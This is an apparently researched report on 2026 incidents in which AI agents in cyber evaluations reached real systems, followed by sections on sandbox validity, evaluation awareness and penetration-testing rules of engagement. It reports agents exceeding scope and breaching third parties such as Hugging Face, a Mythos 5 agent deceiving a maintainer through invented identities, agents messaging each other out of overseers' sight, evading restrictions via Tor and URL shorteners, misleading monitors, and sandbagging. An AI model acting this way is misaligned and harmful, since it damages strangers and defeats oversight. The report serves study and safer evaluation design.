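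Instructions also lost their effect quickly in these experiments. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more turns had passed. A scope statement at the top of the prompt may be thousands of turns old by the time the agent finds a way out.

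Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the answers, and it considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than any single percentage. Small changes in the wording of a question changed the models' answers. Anthropic also looked inside the models for signs of doubt about what they wrote, and found only weak ones. There may be no clear answer to whether Mythos 5 "really believed" it was in a simulation, but the effect on the database's owner was the same either way.

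In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, the newer models had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

Using a second AI model to monitor the first can also fail. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, over the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged around 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled it too. With the agent's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads reasoning text can therefore miss an agent that is mistaken, as well as one that conceals its intentions. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

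Irregular argues that the incident involving the company name reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real domain lacked several common security practices and most leading models could have broken in. This is convincing about capabilities, since Claude got in using weak passwords and similar basic faults, but much less so about behaviour, given what Anthropic found when it re-ran the transcripts.

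Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, told The Record that Irregular's account was "full of excuses". The Record also suggested that Irregular may have contradicted itself by calling manual log review insufficient while promising to do more of it. But Irregular's position is that manual review is necessary but not enough on its own, which seems reasonable when the logs are full of attacks that the agents were supposed to make.

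### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and the day after Anthropic had identified its first three cases, which it had not yet made public. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and internet access allowed. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used public tunnelling services to make its attack tools reachable from the internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

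Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to plant malicious code in someone else's software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project it apparently thought was part of the exercise. It opened an account and submitted a change that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code. It then created a second account, posing as a different person, to endorse the change. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and hid instructions in a bug report, hoping an AI coding assistant would read and obey them.

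People outside AISI noticed before AISI told anyone. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent denied it, then backed up the denial from its second account. Its reasoning shows that it waited a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it would look independent. The maintainer refused the change.

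AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that this stood out because the agents already had ordinary internet access and no obvious need for Tor. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself, so an agent that had stuck to the permitted connection might have gone on for longer.

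Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Those affected learned within about a week that they had been dealing with a government test, much sooner than in Anthropic's cases. Until then, the maintainer and the student had to treat it as a real attack.

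AISI has found no real-world harm from the agent's actions, although some had limited effects in contained circumstances. AISI says it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to iTnews, the agent concluded at one point in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the scenario. Opus 4.7 had made much the same mistake with the company it attacked. Risky Bulletin reports that internal guardrails sometimes kept Mythos 5 from hacking more extensively.

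Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", because AISI gave agents an attack task, switched off the filters and left the network open. Those conditions explain how an agent could attack strangers, but not why one invented several people to deceive a maintainer, which nobody had asked it to do. AISI identified no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs by five of the seven models, though some of those models may simply have been less capable.

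AISI had some warning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which it published on 21 July, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it now admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its first account of the incident, in August, gave considerable weight to its own design choices, including the misconfigured prompts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and, as its title indicates, treats the model's behaviour as a failure in its own right. The problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

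### Controls that the agents broke through

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the classifiers OpenAI uses in its products. The agents worked in containers and got their software packages through an internal cache.

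The trouble started during training, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May with links it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package cache and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the cache asking whether any other agent had a file it needed but couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the cache served as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections.

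On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the cache to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

A week later, on 4 July, the agents used the cache so heavily that it stopped working. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the cache offline, restricted what agents could do with it and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood that the agents were working together.

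Starting on 8 July, agents used another, previously unknown flaw in the cache to reach the internet. They had also found a new way to leave each other messages. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the message board and internet access were available. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The fix in early July closed particular holes but couldn't remove what the model had learned from using them.

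The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks or other helpful material. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and on 10 July one agent posted 14 of them to the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

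According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents that breached Hugging Face also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at a service that OpenAI hasn't named.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, when neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later an internal alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to look again at its own agents. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials it had found while investigating. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI realised the two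 companies were investigating the same incident when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

Hugging Face therefore spent at least four days dealing with an attacker it couldn't identify, while OpenAI, which could have identified it, was asking whether its own files were safe. The alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The on-call staff's mistake is understandable, though, because agents can be expected to run port sweeps in a hacking test. The more informative sign was that agents were passing each other messages through a system meant for software packages, which no ExploitGym task required.

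OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assess how its agents behaved. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI was discussing a review with METR in August. So far, the explanations of the Anthropic and AISI cases come mainly from the organisations that ran the tests. METR's involvement should help, but it needs the developer's agreement, whereas an official accident investigator usually has a right to the evidence.

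### How often a test goes wrong

In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs involved a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk *p* independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As a rough estimate, that is about 35% for 10,000 runs, a plausible number given that Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

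The runs were not independent, however. Four of the six used the same task and company name, and a different name would probably have prevented all four. Counting each incident once gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000 runs and lowers the chance of a breach in 10,000 runs to around 19%. That estimate is still very uncertain because it rests on only three incidents, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 46%.

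The averages also don't show how unevenly the risk was spread. A run in a properly sealed environment had almost no chance of reaching a stranger by this route, while a run of the flawed task had a much higher chance than 1 in 23,500. A team that repeats one flawed task 10,000 times could therefore cause many more breaches than a team that runs 10,000 sound tasks, which may cause none. The same flaw can also affect several developers at once if they share a supplier, as happened to Irregular's customers. Checking each task before using it should therefore reduce the risk more than running fewer tests.

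Adding the January incident doesn't improve the estimate, because it came from transcripts that the first review had missed. Dividing seven runs by the 481 million transcripts in the later search would give an even worse estimate, since most of those transcripts had nothing to do with cyber evaluations. Irregular reports fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure, but Irregular was counting different runs.

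AISI's rate of 8%, about 2,000 times Anthropic's, measures something different. AISI counted runs with any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into somebody's system. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained it. AISI's misconfigured prompts may also have raised its rate.

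The 8% is an average over very different models. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates are more relevant than Anthropic's 1 in 23,500 to a team about to give an agent an open connection, though they come from only two cyber ranges and a few dozen runs of each leading model.

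## What a test loses when it is cut off from live systems

A sandbox result supports a claim about live systems only as far as the sandbox resembles them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but it may not do as well on real problems, which don't come from that set.

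*Baselines Before Architecture* tested agents on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each in its own container. The researchers planted a new random flag for every attempt so that an agent couldn't succeed by remembering an old one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, solved 70 of the 104 in each of two passes. It would probably solve about two-thirds of similar challenges, but that doesn't mean it could break into two-thirds of businesses' web applications, many of which may not have these kinds of flaws. The researchers caution that the benchmark is no substitute for real penetration testing, where scoping, finding a way in and coping with adaptive defences can matter as much as the attack itself.

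### Which way the differences push the result

A sandbox can make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it would be outside, and the same difference sometimes does both.

| Difference from a live system | How it can overstate the agent's ability | How it can understate it |
|---|---|---|
| No active defenders | Nobody blocks the agent, changes a password or disconnects a machine | Rarely does |
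| Planted flaws | The agent knows that a way in exists | Real systems may have easier flaws than the ones the testers planted |
| Few machines | There is less to search and less to get lost in | The agent can't give up on a hard target and find a weaker one |
| No real users | Nobody becomes suspicious and raises the alarm | Nobody is there to be careless or to fall for a trick |
| Missing tools | Rarely does | The agent can't download a program or look up a manual |

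Defenders could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the agent at each step, independently. Only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and the success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. Real detection isn't independent from step to step, and an agent that knew about the defenders might work more quietly, so the calculation shows only how quickly small risks of detection add up.

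The incidents of 2026 show the opposite bias, where a test understates the risk. Claude Opus 4.7 failed against its simulated target but got into a real company, and Anthropic's research model scanned the internet until it found a company it could break into. An attacker who doesn't care which company to attack needs only one with poor security, and a range with a single well-built target doesn't measure whether a model can find and break into one.

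In AISI's incident, one real user opened the agent's malicious code and another warned the maintainer about it. Neither would have happened on a simulated GitHub without users.

Testing a model without the right tools can greatly understate its ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

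Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, while a failed one sets no upper bound. The lower bound, however, applies only to the conditions of the test. For example, taking over an undefended network doesn't show that an agent could take over a defended one. Evaluators should therefore report which defences and tools were present along with the score.

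### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation can be harmed. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. It used 746 transcripts of chats and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered several questions about it, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

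The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best.

These numbers depend heavily on the method. GPT-5.4 pointed to a test at most 5% of the time when researchers asked about the motive behind certain programming and office tasks, but more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same tasks had come from. The style of the transcripts also mattered. In a separate comparison, all the models rated real-use transcripts as more convincing when a Claude model had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in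 scores.

A model may be reacting partly to a test's format or style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness they measure.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model would notice a test unprompted or change its behaviour. They cite other work on both questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rate of recognition may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

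Several research groups have also found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to evaluation awareness. Strengthening or suppressing those patterns changed how the models behaved in safety tests. This is better evidence than a model's remarks because the researchers altered the suspected cause and observed the effect. However, altering a model's internals may also change other things.

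*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the prompt usually tells the model that it is in a test. This matters little if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can break in, provided the agent isn't sandbagging. It matters much more if the question is whether the agent would leave a stranger's server alone, since the agent may stay in scope because it suspects someone is watching, or attack because it believes the server's owner isn't real. Anthropic had this difficulty when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident, because its newer models recognised the simulation.

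### Real systems that look simulated

In the incidents, Anthropic's models often made the opposite error and took real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that cyber ranges commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a model has left the range. Mythos 5 also explained away stronger evidence. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that verify websites' identities, and concluded that they were fake. When security companies' scanners began installing its malicious package, it took them for scripted actors.

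A more realistic sandbox can make the result more valid, but it also makes it harder for the agent to recognise that a system is real if the sandbox leaks. Making the sandbox obviously artificial would help the agent tell the difference, but would also make the test easier to recognise.

It is better to keep the range realistic and give the agent a true rule that it can follow without guessing what is real. The prompt can list the exercise's addresses and tell the agent to treat everything else as someone else's property. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its prompt had clearly explained the scope. As with any instruction in a prompt, the network still has to enforce the rule.

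A rule that tells the agent what is off limits works for measuring hacking ability, but it spoils a test of whether the agent respects boundaries that nobody has pointed out. To test that, researchers can put imitation outsiders, such as a fake company unrelated to the task, inside a sealed range and see whether the agent attacks them.

### Copies of AI products

Researchers who test AI products have a similar problem. Their local copy is usually the same model, or one like it, running in an agent program they set up themselves. The deployed product may also have filters, a memory of earlier sessions, and connections to the user's accounts, and it may be updated frequently.

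Leaving out the filters makes attacks look more successful than they would be against the product. Leaving out memory can hide attacks in which the product stores a malicious instruction and follows it later. Testing a copy with no connected accounts may show that an attacker can hijack the agent but not how much damage would follow. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were serious partly because of the accounts the agent could reach. Later updates can make the test overstate or understate the risk, since the operator may fix a flaw or introduce a new one.

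The agent program and model can greatly affect how often hidden instructions succeed, even on the same website. In Wang and colleagues' tests on an imitation shop, the success rate varied by almost 27 percentage points between set-ups. A researcher who builds a copy of a product from a different agent program shouldn't present the copy's success rate as the product's.

Real use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. When earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

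OpenAI wants to use what it learns from people using a model to strengthen its evaluations before it gives more people access. Use and testing therefore complement each other, although the first users are staff, and their use is itself close to a test. An outside researcher can do something similar by finding attacks on a copy and asking the operator to help check a few of them on the deployed product. The published result should give the product's version, the date of the test and the filters that were active.

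### The argument over internet access

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, announced the open letter on cyber-capable models on 13 October 2026, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026). NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* later reported 463 from 34 countries. A later list of 499 includes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun.

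The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test models with cyberattack capabilities to adopt strong containment immediately. They want these organisations to "initially default to air gapping" the models, which means isolating them from outside networks. They apparently don't expect this to be permanent. They also propose an international body that would set standards for containment methods that allow internet access. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

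Infocom reports that, for models that stay connected, the signatories want the range of permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict whether a model's behaviour will lead to a security failure. These models would presumably get few permissions at present, since the organisations involved failed to predict the incidents that prompted the letter.

Some of the public replies don't address internet access. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that LeCun, who did not sign, attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. But the signatories also blame poor engineering. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".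 If LeCun is right, that is a reason to build better sandboxes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, which is an argument against new oversight rather than against cutting tests off from the internet.

People who have worked at OpenAI have raised more practical objections. Steven Adler, a former researcher there, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He doubts that the security benefit would justify such a large burden on a company that did this alone. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes Adler and an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explains that training runs need many outside resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create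 and change test environments.

TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, even though it has taken its most advanced models off the live internet during training. Both can be true because a company can stop its models from browsing while its monitoring software stays connected.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as an air gap. NDTV describes it as a physical disconnection, while dpa-AFX includes logical isolation, in which software or network settings block the connection. OpenAI's stored copy of the web comes fairly close to what the signatories want if logical isolation is enough, but Adler's objection about cost becomes much stronger if the disconnection has to be physical.

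OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides. On 20 September, a model found a way out of the company's offline environment through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the environment from the internet would have prevented this. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its research environments, using hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. According to its statement in ETV Bharat, the agents found ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels between machines, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging its own defences, and it accepts that more capable models may find weaknesses these agents missed.

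Evaluators have allowed internet access mainly to make tools available, as AISI did, and to make tests more realistic. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risks.

Anthropic took a more cautious position on 9 October, when it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes the cases that led to the decision. In one, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, found a flaw in one of the tool's scripts and used it to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, so it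 lost some measurements.

Internet access can also make a test less valid. Infocom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a sandbox's restrictions and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. If so, its score would partly have measured its ability to find the answers. An evaluator who gives agents open internet access has to rule out this kind of copying for every success.

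Disconnection seems the right default for testing models that can carry out cyberattacks. Testers can bring most of the tools, manuals and software packages into the sandbox beforehand. They can't bring in real users and defenders, but an agent on an attack task shouldn't interact with them without permission anyway. The signatories' proposal covers deployment as well as testing, but the case for disconnection is weaker for ordinary browsing products, which are of little use without the live web.

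### Between a sealed sandbox and the live internet

Testers can reduce some of the differences between a sandbox and live systems without connecting an agent to the internet. ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face breach, asks agents to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Real flaws lack the unnatural neatness of planted ones, though a model may have seen published descriptions of them during training. Using real flaws doesn't make the sandbox more secure, as the breach showed.

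A replica supplied by the system owner can preserve much more, because the owner knows the software versions, network layout and settings that an outsider would have to guess. The owner can also fill the replica with invented customer records and have its own security staff defend it. The operator of an AI product can provide a separate version with the usual filters and memory, connected to dummy accounts. This is probably the best arrangement when the owner is willing, but the owner has to pay for it and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses. The replica will also become outdated. Before the test, someone must remove any working passwords or connections to the real system, because an agent could use them to reach it. When no replica is close enough, the owner can permit a test on the real system, as in an authorised test of agents on a university network.

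Testers can also use recorded activity instead of a live system. Williams and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, proposed replacing the model's last reply in a real conversation with one written by another model. The user's words are then genuine, and nobody outside the test receives the new reply. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the difference between conversations written by Claude and those written by other models remained, so the method doesn't remove every clue. It also works less well for agents, because a recording doesn't include a website's response to actions the original agent never took.

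Read-only access lets an agent open live web pages but not log in, upload files or submit forms. This gives the agent current information and removes many of the ways it can affect other people. But read-only access is harder to enforce than it sounds, because even a request for a page can carry data in the web address, and a badly designed site may act on that data. The Tribune reports that Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it.

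Anthropic has since built automatic blocking into its web tools. When the company tested the blocking against the reported cases, it stopped all of them, though new cases would be a harder test. A stored copy of the web is safer than read-only access to the live web, and it is sufficient unless a question depends on up-to-date pages.

A team can also begin offline and use live systems only for the questions it can't answer there. After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time before restoring access. In the shopping example, the team can use its own copy of the shop to test whether the agent obeys a malicious review. It can ask the real shop to check whether its filters would catch the review, without involving the agent. The team needs to connect the agent to the live shop only to study how the two interact.

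Good behaviour offline is weak evidence that an agent will behave well online, because the agent may have recognised that it was being tested. The live stage therefore needs its own technical limits and someone ready to stop it.

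## What penetration testers agree before they start

Penetration testers were attacking live systems with permission long before AI agents existed. Before they start, they and their client agree on written rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* for NIST, mainly for US federal agencies. It describes what the rules of engagement should contain and includes a template that other organisations can adapt.

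The rules of engagement set the boundaries of a test, as an ordinary assessment plan does, but they also permit actions that the client's policies usually forbid, such as breaking into a server.

Some organisations test their own security. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, has a red team, a group of employees who attack the company as an intruder would. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* applies to all of the team's work, and the team can add rules when it plans a particular operation.

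### Who signs

At a minimum, the leader of the test team and someone from the client's senior management, such as the chief information officer, should sign the agreement. Their signatures record that both sides understand the scope. The manager's seniority matters because the person who wants the test may not control the systems. The head of a web team, for example, probably can't permit an attack on the company's payroll database.

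Scarfone and colleagues recommend always involving lawyers in intrusive tests. An outside testing firm may have to pay for damage it causes, so the lawyers may add clauses that limit its liability or make the client cover it.

GitLab's red team keeps its stealth operations secret from most staff. Each operation needs approval from the senior manager responsible for the team, at least one leader from the security incident response team, and every "trusted participant", meaning everyone who knows about the operation. GitLab records the approvals together with the scope they cover, which makes it harder to claim later that approval for one plan also covered another.

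Testers who want to deviate from the agreed rules need permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the document or whoever is in command. This comes up often, since a successful attack tends to reveal further systems. A tester who breaks into a web server and finds a connection to a sister company has to stop and ask.

### Which systems and which techniques

The document should identify the systems in scope by network address. Scarfone and colleagues also call for an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client can't risk losing. The list is useful because a scope usually consists of address ranges, and a single range can easily cover 2,048 addresses, one of which may belong to the payroll database.

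The document should also describe the permitted techniques in detail. If the testers will crack passwords, for example, it should state how they will obtain the passwords. If they may install files on the client's machines, it should state what happens to the files afterwards. Prohibitions need unambiguous wording.

*Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security company Praetorian, limits password spraying (trying a likely password on many accounts) to one attempt per account per hour. A program can enforce that limit because it is a number. The rules also permit "low-volume port scanning", which a program can enforce only if someone defines "low-volume" as a number.

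GitLab's red team may use fake identities and try to trick colleagues over company email and chat. It may not do so through their personal email or social networks, enter their home networks, or use a camera or microphone without the owner's explicit permission. The team may target a company laptop only if the employee who uses it has agreed. An employee who changes their mind after an attack can have the team delete any data it took.

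### Timing, data and emergencies

Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing a busy system in the evening, when a failure would affect fewer people. GitLab generally avoids weekends and holidays because it doesn't want to call security staff in from their time off. If a test could overload a server and an expert would have to repair it, there may be few suitable times to run it.

Testers can come across passwords, customer records and private messages, some of which may belong to people other than the client. The rules of engagement should specify how the testers store and send this data and when they destroy it. Some clients cut off the testers' access as soon as the testers submit the final report, then have one of their own staff check that the data is gone. The report also needs protection, since an attacker could exploit the weaknesses it describes.

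Each side names a main contact and a backup whom the other can reach during the test. The document also lists the addresses of the testers' machines, which helps the client's administrators distinguish the test from a real attack.

Scarfone and colleagues consider the section on incidents critical. It defines what counts as an incident, when the testers must halt, and who can let them resume. If the testers find signs of a real intruder, for example, they should report them immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the client responds. They should also log every command with its time, tool and source address. If a server fails during the test, the log can show whether the testers caused it.

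If GitLab's red team suspects that it has affected a production system, it suspends the related activity, tells every trusted participant and brings in the engineers on call if necessary. It also pauses a stealth operation when someone asks through a designated channel whether suspicious activity is the team's, and resumes only after it has a definite answer. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after a port sweep. Under a rule like GitLab's, they would have paused the run while they investigated.

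### Systems the client does not own

A client can't authorise tests on systems that belong to someone else. An online shop may rent its servers from a hosting company, use a second company to take payments and a third to send email. The shop can permit an attack on its own software but not on the payment company's servers, even though every order passes through them.

Scarfone and colleagues say that if part of the client's network is on someone else's network, the other owner must usually consent to the plan in writing. They give the same advice for systems that several organisations share, such as a computer that runs virtual machines for different customers. An attack on one of those machines could slow the others down, and a flaw in the hypervisor could give the testers access to them. GitLab includes the outside services it uses for business in the scope of testing, but its red team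 gets the owner's permission where necessary.

Large cloud providers can't negotiate a separate agreement for every test, so they publish standing policies. These typically let customers test the resources they rent but forbid traffic floods and attacks on shared infrastructure or other customers. The terms differ between providers and services and can change without the testers noticing, so the team should read the current policy for every service in scope and attach a dated copy to the rules of engagement. The client still has to give permission, because the provider's policy covers only the provider's interests.

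A third party may own the network that a test comes from. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test can look malicious to the staff of any network it crosses and may break that network's rules. A team that attacks its client from a rented cloud machine should therefore check both the client's policies and the cloud provider's.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In September 2019, a county sheriff in Iowa arrested Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, two penetration testers from the security company Coalfire who were breaking into a courthouse as part of their job. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*, quoting Ars Technica, states that they had written authorisation from the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts.

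In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men say their authorisation covered physical break-ins at five locations and that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. By their account, a state trooper found them at one of these, the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. At the Dallas County Courthouse, they found a door unlocked late at night, closed it, and got back in by bypassing it. The alarm went off, and they stayed to wait for the police.

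Six officers arrived, confirmed the testers' identities and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them taken to jail. Diaz (2026) writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that Leonard spent less than a minute with them before deciding to do so. Martin Diaz was the testers' lawyer, so this is their side's account.

The testers spent about 20 hours in jail and got out on $100,000 bail, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. They faced charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security* reports that the county reduced the charges to trespassing in October and dropped them before trial.

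Scarfone and colleagues recommend that anyone testing physical security carry a signed form with contact details to show the police. The testers' proof of permission seems to have worked well, since both the trooper and the six officers accepted their authorisation. The dispute was about what the Judicial Branch had permitted and whether it had the authority to permit it.

On the first point, SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the Judicial Branch said after the arrests that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. But Briefly reports that the rules of engagement explicitly allowed physical attacks, including picking locks, as long as they caused no significant damage. If so, the clause on techniques was fairly clear. The Judicial Branch may have meant only breaking down doors, which would be consistent with the rules,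 or it may have signed something it hadn't thought through.

Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019) reproduces a statement that the State Court Administration made a week or so later. The statement describes companies such as Coalfire as simulating attacks with the same techniques that any attacker may use. This wording is a poor basis for a contract because it includes physical break-ins, and a client who agrees to it may be thinking only of attacks made by computer.

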